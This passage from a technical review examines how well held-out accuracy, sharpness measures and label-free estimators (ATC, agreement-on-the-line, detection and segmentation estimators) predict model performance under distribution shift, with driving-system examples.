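Validation accuracy was as good a predictor as sharpness for the mildest corruption but considerably worse for the stronger ones. This is the study's best evidence that a complexity measure can add information beyond validation accuracy when conditions change a lot. But it comes from very few sets, and the rankings of the measures were unstable, with no measure among the five best at both severity 1 and severity 2.

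It is also unclear whether the results extend to better networks. On the ResNet, the sharpness measures had an average regret of 0.338, hardly better than random choice (0.364). That average covers 12 measures, including some poor ones, and only six sets. The study did not include transformers, large datasets or training with heavy data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images), all common in current practice.

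### Why the results on sharpness conflict

Part of the conflict comes from the learning rate. Higher learning rates tend to produce flatter networks, but whether those networks are also better depends on where training starts. Nakai and colleagues trained networks from random weights. When only the learning rate differed, sharpness had a correlation of 0.25 with the gap on CIFAR-10-C and 0.46 with the gap on CIFAR-10-P, so flatter networks tended to have smaller gaps. CLIP starts with features learned from a far larger and more varied dataset than ImageNet. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that a high learning rate changes these features more, which makes them less robust. The models fine-tuned with high learning rates were flatter and did worse on shifted images. In both cases, sharpness partly reflects the learning rate that developers chose.

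Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because the 56 vision transformers trained only on ImageNet also showed no benefit from flatness. To test whether dataset size was responsible, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, flatter networks had clearly lower error on clean images. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and error was 0.30 for one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 for another. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups, and the pattern was less clear on corrupted images for both architectures. The relationship between flatness and error therefore depends on architecture and augmentation even on a small dataset.

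The kind of shift probably also matters. Noise changes each image only slightly, and a network whose loss changes slowly with its input should tolerate that. This is consistent with how well the input-gradient norm did on CIFAR-10-C and the Jacobian norm did on rotated digits. A sketch of a dog differs greatly from any photograph of one, so tolerance of small changes may not help there. It may not help on HANS either, where models that rely on a shortcut do poorly, because two models can be equally insensitive to small changes while only one relies on the shortcut.

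Andriushchenko and colleagues also mostly compare sharpness with error, while the main results of Nakai and colleagues concern the gap. Ranking networks by error can give the opposite order to ranking them by the gap when some of them do not fit their training data.

Finally, "sharpness" has many definitions, and none of them suits all data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a simple network whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, where each effective weight is the product of two trained weights. With suitable scaling, its average sharpness over random changes is the sum of the absolute values of the effective weights, and its worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. A solution with effective weights $(2,0,0)$ is therefore flatter than one with $(1,1,1)$ by average sharpness (2 versus 3), but sharper by worst-case sharpness (2 versus 1). Average sharpness is the better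 guide if only a few inputs affect the correct output, and worst-case sharpness is better if all of them matter about equally. Choosing between the definitions therefore requires knowing something about the true relation between inputs and outputs.

None of these five studies tested a driving model. Of the shifts a car meets, sensor noise and slight lens blur are most like CIFAR-10-C, so sharpness and input gradients would be reasonable measures to test on a pedestrian detector. A new city with unfamiliar signs is more like the sketches and HANS, where sharpness either did not predict performance or predicted it in the wrong direction.

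## Comparisons of many models: when held-out accuracy tracks shifted accuracy

In the previous section's experiments, few complexity measures predicted shifted performance better than held-out accuracy did. Other researchers have tested how well held-out accuracy predicts it by running hundreds or thousands of models on both ordinary and shifted test data. The models rank in nearly the same order on both under many shifts, but under others the ranking on ordinary data stops predicting the ranking on shifted data, or is even reversed. The outcome depends a lot on the kind of shift.

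### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They then tested models spanning a decade, including some that predate deep learning.

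Every model did worse on the new images, but the order hardly changed. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Errors multiplied by | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.8 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 2.3 | 23 → 24 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 1.9 | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1.6 | 1 → 3 |
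| ImageNet, ResNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 1.5 | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 1.3 | 64 → 64 |

A straight line fits each set of results well. On ImageNet, the new accuracy is about 1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the slope is 1.69, so a model that scores one point higher on the original test scores about 1.7 points higher on the new one.

Sampling error is about 1 point, too small to explain the drops. Overuse of the old test sets is also an unlikely explanation, because it should have hurt the newest models most. Those models had been through the most rounds of tuning, but they generally lost the fewest points. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, ImageNet accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. A small difference in how people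 picked the photographs therefore lowered accuracy by as much as the field had raised it in about five years.

### The line on other shifts

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same pattern on a much wider range of shifts, using more than 3,000 models. It plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its ID accuracy on a *probit* scale, which converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of a bell curve lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3.1. The scale has no upper limit, so a straight line does not have to bend as accuracy nears 100%.

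The table gives the $R^2$ of each fitted line, which is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | the new ImageNet test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same classes, from ImageNet photographs | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
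| Computer-drawn objects | altered lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Neural networks and much older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line relating held-out accuracy to shifted accuracy. Training a model for longer, changing its settings or using more data changed both accuracies together, so the model stayed on the line. Earlier work had found that, on several of these shifts, many techniques meant to make models robust do not lift them above the line. Pretraining on other data sometimes does, as it did on the wildlife photographs.

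The relationship between held-out and shifted accuracy is much stronger than domain adaptation theory would suggest. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues tightly constrains the target error only when it is close to the source error. In these comparisons, the source error often differs greatly from the target error but still predicts it almost perfectly.

Some shifts did not follow the linear trend. In Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset, models check tissue samples for cancer, and the shifted test samples come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise also did not follow the trend.

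### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which held-out and shifted accuracy are linearly related on the probit scale. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input $x$ is $\mu y$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ outputs the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. Its accuracy on the probit scale is $\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$, which is the mean of $y\,\theta\cdot x$ divided by its standard deviation.

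The shift multiplies the signal $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and it also moves the signal a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Substituting the new values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_T)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function and $\text{acc}_S$ and $\text{acc}_T$ are the accuracies on source and target. The first term is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second is a model's deviation from it. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any weights that training fixed beforehand, so the deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. With 100,000 dimensions, $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=\sigma=1$, it is below 0.005 with 95% probability.

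The crucial assumption is that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the models' weights. This assumption fails in the earlier example of a feature whose meaning reverses, because the shift acts on the feature that one model uses and the other ignores.

The model also explains why noise can weaken the linear relationship between held-out and shifted accuracy. Suppose one classifier uses a feature with signal 2 and standard deviation 1, and another uses a feature with signal 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Both are 97.7% accurate, which is 2 on the probit scale. If a bad camera then adds noise of standard deviation 1 to both features, the first classifier falls to 92.1% and the second to 57.9%. If the added noise instead has the same standard deviation as the feature it affects, both fall to 92.1%. Miller and colleagues found the same contrast on CIFAR-10, where the linear fit had an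 $R^2$ of 0.44 when they added independent noise of equal variance to every pixel, and 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

### Rank and safety

A perfect line lets developers pick the best model, but the best model may still be unsafe. Take a slope of 0.7, which Miller and colleagues used in a simulation, and a line through zero:

| ID error | Shifted error | Errors multiplied by |
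|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| 2.3% | 8.1% | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 |

The ranking stays the same, but the best model goes from one error in 1,000 to one in 65. The error rate grows by the largest factor for the most accurate models, as it also did on Recht and colleagues' new test sets. Better models lose fewer percentage points of accuracy, which can make them look more robust than they are. For a pedestrian detector, the number of missed pedestrians matters more than the drop in points.

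The slope is also unknown before deployment. With a slope of 0.9, the third model's shifted error would be 0.27%, less than a fifth of the figure in the table, at the same ID accuracy. Fitting the line requires labelled target data, although the rate at which models agree on unlabelled data can sometimes replace the labels. Developers who have seen a line on one shift can reasonably expect one on similar shifts, as Miller and colleagues suggest, but they would still need to know whether the new shift is similar.

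### Inverse correlations

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found conflicts between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data on Camelyon17 and, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. Some researchers had concluded from results like those above that the two never conflict in practice.

One study of Camelyon17 took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the retrained versions with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in ID accuracy were tiny, so the study also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. These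 models covered a much wider range of ID accuracy, and their shifted accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. The last gains on the training hospitals may have come from features that are useful only there.

Earlier studies had missed this trade-off because of how they sampled models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and pooled all ten groups, the models had nearly equal ID accuracy but widely varying shifted accuracy, so the plotted points formed a vertical line with no visible trade-off.

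The clearest downward trend on Camelyon17 comes from models that the researchers deliberately trained to differ from one another, and ordinary training would rarely produce such models. But on two of the other datasets, research papers from different years and birds against land or water backgrounds, standard training methods also showed a clear trade-off between ID and shifted accuracy. Stopping each run at its highest ID accuracy gave a worse model for the shifted data than stopping at another point. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that no reliable method is available for finding the better model.

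### Memorized label noise

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies one set of conditions that reverses the trend. The researchers trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5, using images whose colour partly predicted the label. They gave some training images the wrong label and trained the networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. In the shifted test data, colour was a weaker clue. ID and shifted accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were, networks with higher ID accuracy did worse on the shifted data.

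A second experiment separated the causes. It used over 400 networks and a version of the satellite images in which the region of the world predicts the label. The correlation was negative only when the researchers corrupted each label with 50% probability and the networks memorized the corrupted labels. It was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker with corrupted labels when training stopped before the networks had memorized them all.

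In their theory, a classifier that memorizes wrong labels must put weight on *nuisance features*, which are irrelevant to the task, because the features that determine the true label cannot account for a wrong one. A shift in the nuisance features can then change the classifier's answers.

Suppose a linear classifier uses $k$ nuisance features with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. The shift moves each of these features by a random amount with spread $\sigma$. On average it pushes against the classifier's weights, so that it lowers the score by at least $\gamma\tau k$. If no score exceeds $C$, and $C$ is below $\gamma\tau k$, a positive answer survives only if chance makes up the difference. The probability that the shift flips it is at least

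$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{(\gamma\tau k-C)^2}{2k\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

For example, let $\tau=M=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$, $\sigma=1$ and $C=2$. The shift then flips at least 22% of positive answers with 50 nuisance features and at least 98.9% with 100.

More training data can lower shifted accuracy when some labels are wrong, because a larger dataset with the same rate of wrong labels contains more of them for the model to memorize. In a simulation with one useful feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy.

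Sanyal and colleagues argue that the conditions are natural, but the condition on the direction of the shift is demanding. In their simulation, the clear reversal required the average shift to lie within about 45 degrees of the direction that hurts the classifier most. The linear relationship between held-out and shifted accuracy returned as the angle approached 90 degrees, and a random direction in 300 dimensions is typically within about 3 degrees of that. The two theories are compatible because Miller and colleagues assume a shift that is unrelated to what models have learned, while Sanyal and colleagues assume one that works against it.

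### Which shifts the benchmarks contain

It is hard to judge from benchmarks how common the second kind of shift is in deployment, because many were not designed to include it. *Spawrious* (2023) introduces a set of images with deliberate spurious correlations and compares it with existing collections. Most of those collections test whether a model copes with a new domain, such as a new style of picture, not whether it copes when a useful shortcut becomes misleading. The satellite test images, for example, differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer, although labels are distributed differently in Africa than elsewhere.

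The $R^2$ of 0.984 on those images is therefore weak evidence about a shift that reverses a shortcut. We could not use it to predict, for instance, how a detector that recognizes stop signs by their redness would rank in a country with many other red signs. But a spurious correlation in the training data does not automatically destroy the relationship between held-out and shifted accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues added one to the satellite training images, tested on images without it, and still found that the two accuracies were positively correlated when the labels were clean. Their test removed the shortcut instead of reversing it, which is a milder change.

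### Models with nearly equal scores

Developers usually choose among models with similar held-out scores, and rarely between AlexNet and a modern network. Models with similar scores may still behave differently after a shift, a problem called underspecification, which the earlier road-sign example illustrated. The 50 copies of BERT in the previous section are one case, and the models with 95% ID accuracy on Camelyon17 are another. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is the usual reference for the problem.

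Underspecification can occur even when a line fits the models almost perfectly. Suppose the shifted accuracies of a large collection of models have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each model typically lies 1 point off the line. The line's $R^2$ is then $1-1^2/15^2$, or 0.996. If only the strongest candidates are kept, and their predicted accuracies have a standard deviation of half a point while their distances from the line are as large as before, $R^2$ falls to $0.5^2/(0.5^2+1^2)=0.2$. Held-out accuracy therefore separates good models from bad ones very well but is a poor guide to which of the good ones is best. In Recht and colleagues' results, the top ImageNet model fell to third place on the new images and the fourth rose to first, though their accuracies on those images differed by at most 0.1 points.

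On Camelyon17 the spread is far too large for this to explain, so something else must differ there. Mania and Sra attribute the line to two conditions: inputs are about as likely after the shift as before, and a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong. If the stronger model is right wherever the weaker one is, it will be at least as accurate on any mixture of the same inputs. Models A and B in the first section violate the second condition, which is why their order reversed on the deployment mix.

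### Choosing a model

If held-out accuracy does not reliably separate close candidates, developers could try validating on shifted data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares ways of doing this in DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets with several domains each. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks with nine algorithms, eight of which are designed to learn features that carry over to new domains.

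One selection method validates on held-out images from the training domains. Another leaves out each training domain in turn, validates on that one, and then retrains on all of them. The leave-one-out method did worse, although it seems closer to deployment. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the unseen domain averaged 63.8%, against 67.0% for the simpler method. Most of the difference comes from one dataset, the coloured digits, where the relation between colour and label varies between domains. On the other six datasets, the averages are 68.7% for leave-one-out and 69.5% for the simpler method.

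Choosing settings with labelled images from the test domain gave an accuracy of 68.9%. The coloured digits again account for much of the gain. One algorithm, invariant risk minimization, looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. On the digits, it averaged 70.2% when the researchers chose its settings with test-domain images and 51.8% when they used training-domain images. The candidates therefore included settings that worked much better than those selected by ordinary validation.

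DomainBed's best-known result is that no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any selection method. These experiments date from 2020 and mostly used one mid-sized convolutional network, so they don't show how current models compare.

*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the problem of choosing between similar modern models. It tested 3,000 vision transformers, in three families of different sizes, on ImageNet and eight shifted datasets. Within a family, the accuracy gap between the best and worst architecture averaged 1.39 points on ordinary ImageNet and 3.80 on shifted data, and reached 11.85 on one shift. The gap grew as the images were corrupted more strongly. ID accuracy predicted how the architectures ranked best on the mildest shift and only weakly on the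 others. The architectures with the highest ID accuracy for their size were generally not the best after a shift.

A gap between the extremes of 1,000 models is partly due to chance, particularly on test sets of a few thousand images. The architectures in each family also share the weights of one large network instead of being trained separately. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that such models do as well as separately trained ones, but the architectures might still rank differently under shift if trained separately. The number of weights was the best of the quick predictors they tried, which need little or no training, with a Kendall correlation of 0.36 with shifted accuracy. Larger models tended to do better, contrary to what one would expect from bounds based on size.

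Held-out accuracy cannot rank models that all reach the maximum. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025), almost every model had perfect ID accuracy, but accuracy on new combinations varied widely. *Compositional generalization* means handling new combinations of familiar things, such as a lorry in fog after training on lorries in sunshine and cars in fog.

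They also compared ways of choosing when to stop training, using more than 3,600 training runs. They measured each method against the best test accuracy that a run reached at any point. Stopping at the highest ID validation accuracy fell 9.26 points short of this on average, and validating on one held-out combination fell 9.97 points short. ID validation was only 0.71 points better, and both methods missed a large part of the available accuracy. A single combination is a very small sample of possible shifts, so the result is a reason to doubt validation on one arbitrary shift, but is weaker evidence about validation on many.

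The choice of score matters as well as the choice of data. *Perplexity*, a common score for language models, is the exponential of the average loss, so it depends on confidence as well as correctness. A model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 80% has a perplexity of 1.65. A second model that is right 90% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99.9% has a perplexity of 2.00. Lower perplexity is better, so the less accurate model gets the better score. The second model would need an accuracy of about 92.8% to match the first model's perplexity.

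Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that models with lower perplexity can be less accurate under a shift. They trained a transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, copies with lower perplexity were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities there because it was also among the most confident, and confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply.

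In each case they measured perplexity and accuracy on the same strings. The experiment shows that a developer who has labelled data from the target distribution can still pick the wrong model by comparing models by their loss. It does not test whether perplexity on short strings predicts accuracy on long ones.

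## Estimating shifted accuracy from unlabelled data

Most of the predictors in the previous section need no data from the target. However, developers often have many target inputs without labels. A few cars can record millions of images in a new city, but labelling them is expensive. Several methods use such unlabelled images to estimate how accurate a trained model will be there. Their estimates are within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on many shifts, but badly wrong on others.

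### Average thresholded confidence

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the largest of these is its *confidence*. If a classifier had no calibration error, its average confidence would equal its accuracy. Developers can bring the two closer together on source data with *temperature scaling*, which divides all the classifier's scores by a constant. Average confidence and accuracy usually differ again when the data distribution shifts.

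Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which does not require a classifier's confidence to match its accuracy. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on held-out source data. ATC finds the confidence threshold that 10% of those inputs fall below, then measures the share of target inputs below the same threshold. If that share is 25%, the predicted accuracy is 75%.

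The inputs below the threshold need not be the ones that the classifier gets wrong. Of 1,000 source inputs, the 100 below it might include 60 wrong answers and 40 right ones. That leaves 40 wrong answers above it, and the two groups of 40 cancel out. In general,

$$\text{predicted accuracy}-\text{true accuracy}=\Pr[\text{wrong, above}]-\Pr[\text{right, below}].$$

The estimate is therefore too high if confident mistakes become more common than hesitant right answers.

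Garg and colleagues prove that the balance holds in a version of the earlier task with cows and camels. Suppose the strength of an animal's shape feature is spread evenly between 0.2 and 2.2. The background adds 1 to the correct class's score if it is usual for that animal and subtracts 1 otherwise. On the usual background, the score is at least 1.2, so the answer is always right. On the other background, the answer is wrong when the shape's strength is below 1, which happens 40% of the time. The size of the score also falls below a threshold of 0.4 for 40% of these animals (those with strengths from 0.6 to 1.4), and for none of the animals on their usual background. If the share of unusual backgrounds rises from 10% to 90%, the true error and the predicted error both rise from 4% to 36%.

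The estimate fails if the shape feature changes. Suppose bad light limits its strength to between 0.2 and 1.2. The classifier is then wrong on 80% of the animals on unusual backgrounds, but the threshold counts only 60% of those animals as errors. If 90% of the backgrounds are unusual, the predicted accuracy is 46% and the true accuracy is 28%.

On real images, the estimation error depends heavily on the type of shift. The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points for three methods, all after temperature scaling. The disagreement method trains two copies of a network with different random seeds and estimates the error rate as the share of target inputs on which they disagree.

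| Training data and shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, familiar subgroups | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

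The last four rows use broad classes made by merging ImageNet classes. New subgroups are kinds of animal or object that belong to a training class but were absent from the training data. For example, fire engines would be a new subgroup for a detector that learned the class "lorry" only from delivery lorries. A car moved to another country will encounter new subgroups of vehicles, signs and road users. ATC was the best of the three methods in every row, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most decisions about deployment.

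### Agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use disagreement differently. Fitting the line that relates held-out to shifted accuracy takes labelled target data. *Agreement*, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, needs no labels. Baek and colleagues plotted agreement on source inputs against agreement on target inputs for many pairs of networks and found three regularities:

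1. When the accuracies lie close to a line ($R^2$ of at least 0.95), so do the agreement rates.
2. The two lines then have almost the same slope and intercept.
3. When the accuracies fit a line poorly ($R^2$ of at most 0.75), the agreement rates do too.

The second regularity makes it possible to estimate accuracy. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84.1% of source inputs and 69.1% of target inputs, and another pair on 97.7% and 90.3%. On the probit scale, these are the points $(1,\,0.5)$ and $(2,\,1.3)$, so the line has slope 0.8 and intercept −0.3. For a network with a source accuracy of 93.3%, or 1.5 on the probit scale, the line predicts $0.8\times1.5-0.3=0.9$, or a target accuracy of 81.6%. With real data, the line comes from a regression over all pairs. A refined version, which needs at least three networks, also uses each network's agreement with the others on target inputs and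 solves for all the accuracies at once.

| Shift | $R^2$ of agreement line | Error, refined version | Error, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet test set | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

On the first three shifts, the two methods are about equally good, although ATC tends to do worse on networks with low shifted accuracy. The main advantage of the agreement method is that developers can tell when it fails before they have any labels. On the last two shifts, the agreement rates are scattered, which indicates that the estimate is unreliable and that the network with the best held-out score may not be the best choice.

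Estimates can be imprecise even when the lines fit well. On a second reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set, both lines fitted almost perfectly, but their slopes were 0.77 and 0.84, and the average error was 3.9 points. The lines also seem to match only for neural networks. They differ for older methods, such as nearest neighbours, and no theory yet explains why networks behave differently.

Developers with only one network can compare copies saved during its training. On the new test sets, the resulting accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 points for one trained on ImageNet.

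The warning fails when all the models make the same mistake. Planners trained in Los Angeles would agree about turning right at a red light as often in New York as in Los Angeles if the junctions look the same. The agreement line would have a slope of 1, an intercept of zero and a perfect fit, so the method would predict no loss of accuracy.

### Statistics of the whole dataset

Another approach is to learn from examples how accuracy falls as data move away from the training set. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, made 1,000 or more altered copies of a labelled dataset by replacing the images' backgrounds and changing their colours, brightness or angle. The copies keep the original labels, so Deng and Zheng could measure a classifier's accuracy on each one. They then trained a regression to predict that accuracy from statistics of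 the classifier's internal features.

The simplest version predicts accuracy from one number, the *Fréchet distance*, which measures how much two datasets differ in the mean and covariance of their features. The distance had a rank correlation of about −0.91 with accuracy on the altered copies, but it was less reliable on real datasets. For a classifier trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the regression predicted 79.8% accuracy on the Caltech dataset, while the actual accuracy was 93.4%. Caltech images have plain backgrounds, which puts them far from the training data but also makes the objects easy to recognize.

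A neural network that used the means and covariances as well as the distance predicted an accuracy of 89.4%. Its estimates were within about 2 points for two sets of digits and within 3 points for the other two sets of photographs. The evidence is limited because there were only five real test sets. Deng and Zheng warn that the method assumes the altered copies resemble the real shift. If the target contained entirely different classes, the regression would still produce an accuracy figure, but a meaningless one.

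Tu and colleagues only try to rank models, which is easier. Their score, SoftmaxCorr, is higher when a model is confident and predicts the classes in the right proportions. For $N$ inputs and $K$ classes, let $P$ be the $N\times K$ matrix of the model's probabilities. The matrix $P^\top P/N$ has large off-diagonal entries if the model often splits its probability between two classes. The score is the cosine similarity between this matrix and a diagonal matrix of class frequencies, which are estimated with a large model trained on captioned images. If half the images contain a pedestrian, a model that always gives "no pedestrian" probability 1 scores 0.71. A model that gives "pedestrian" probability 1 on half the images and "no pedestrian" probability 1 on the rest scores 1, even if every prediction is wrong.

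| Shifted data | Held-out accuracy | ATC | SoftmaxCorr |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average of six shifts | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 with strong noise | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | −0.02 | −0.11 | 0.42 |

The figures are Spearman correlations with shifted accuracy. Held-out accuracy predicts poorly on ImageNet, partly because the comparison includes 89 models trained on captioned images, which do not lie on the same line as ordinary classifiers. SoftmaxCorr was the most consistent of the three, but its correlation of 0.42 on Camelyon17 is weak.

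### Why every method needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues showed that no method can estimate target accuracy in every case, a limit similar to the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation. If the classifier can be any function, its target accuracy can be determined only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together allow just one labelling of the target. If they allow two, a classifier that follows the first is perfect if the first is correct but makes mistakes if the second is, and no calculation can show which is correct. Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier.

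Suppose the share of images containing the vague shape at dusk from the first section rises from 1.1% to 2.8%, and the model predicts "no cyclist" for all of them. If the cause is label shift, with cyclists now in 20% of images instead of 1%, then 71% of these predictions are wrong, contributing 2.0 points to the error rate. Under covariate shift, only 9% are wrong, contributing 0.26 points. The frequency of the shape and the model's confidence are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both.

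The usual assumption is covariate shift. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers have mostly studied performance estimation under strong assumptions about the source of the shift, but in practice a change of population and a fault in the data can occur together. For example, a car might drive through an unfamiliar city with a dirty lens.

### Detection and segmentation on roads

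Most of this work concerns classifiers, which give one answer per image. A pedestrian detector returns any number of boxes, and a pedestrian it misses may have no box and therefore no confidence score to average.

Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, estimate mean average precision using boxes that detectors normally discard. A typical detector proposes many overlapping boxes, then keeps the most confident one in each cluster. A confident box surrounded by other confident boxes is probably right. A cluster of many boxes that all have low confidence probably contains no object. A regression converts these two signals into the estimate.

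To test the method, Yoo and colleagues fitted the regression on altered versions of all but one of their labelled datasets and predicted the detector's score on the one left out. The datasets included the driving collections KITTI and Cityscapes. The typical error was 4.6 points for vehicles and 3.6 for pedestrians, compared with 9.2 and 6.6 for ATC. The detectors' true scores on images with artificial noise, blur or weather ranged only from about 0 to 40, so an error of 4.6 points is substantial. Unlike ATC, the method also needs labels from several other datasets.

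Lane detection has a similar problem with missing outputs. If a model finds no lanes, the road may have no markings, or the model may have missed them all. *LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) handles this by combining features of the detected lanes with general features of the image, such as lighting and weather. In tests on shifts in scene, weather and time of day, its average error was 0.117 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and invented lanes. This was better than ATC and four other adapted methods, but a lane detector with a true score of 0.75 could easily get an estimate of 0.63 or 0.87. The rank correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.73.

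Rare classes need separate estimates. In *segmentation*, where a model labels every pixel, most pixels show road, buildings, sky and the like, so an estimate of overall accuracy can be right even when the estimate for pedestrians is wrong. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that class imbalance often makes overconfidence worse. Their tool, MOVAL, corrects a model's confidence separately for each class. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates the error rate by comparing predictions with the class frequencies in the training data. Most of its estimates were within 10 points, and they were less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted classes. But training frequencies are a questionable reference if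 the true mix of classes also changes.

Even a good uncertainty score misses some mistakes. *Semantic Prism* (2026) presents a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes and tested, without adjustment, on 406 road images with fog, night, rain or snow. Its risk score was higher for a wrong pixel than for a right one 91% of the time. The remaining failures included confident errors with low risk scores.

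Unlabelled recordings can also help correct road test results. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, applies importance weighting to driving scenarios. The method compresses each recorded scenario into a short list of numbers and trains a classifier to tell two sets of recordings apart. It then reweights only the kinds of scenario whose frequency differs between the sets, up to a maximum weight. It requires every kind of target scenario to occur in the original test, and scenarios with the same compressed description to have the same expected outcome in both sets. It estimates how the same version of a driving system would score under another mix of conditions, not how a new version would drive.

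### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

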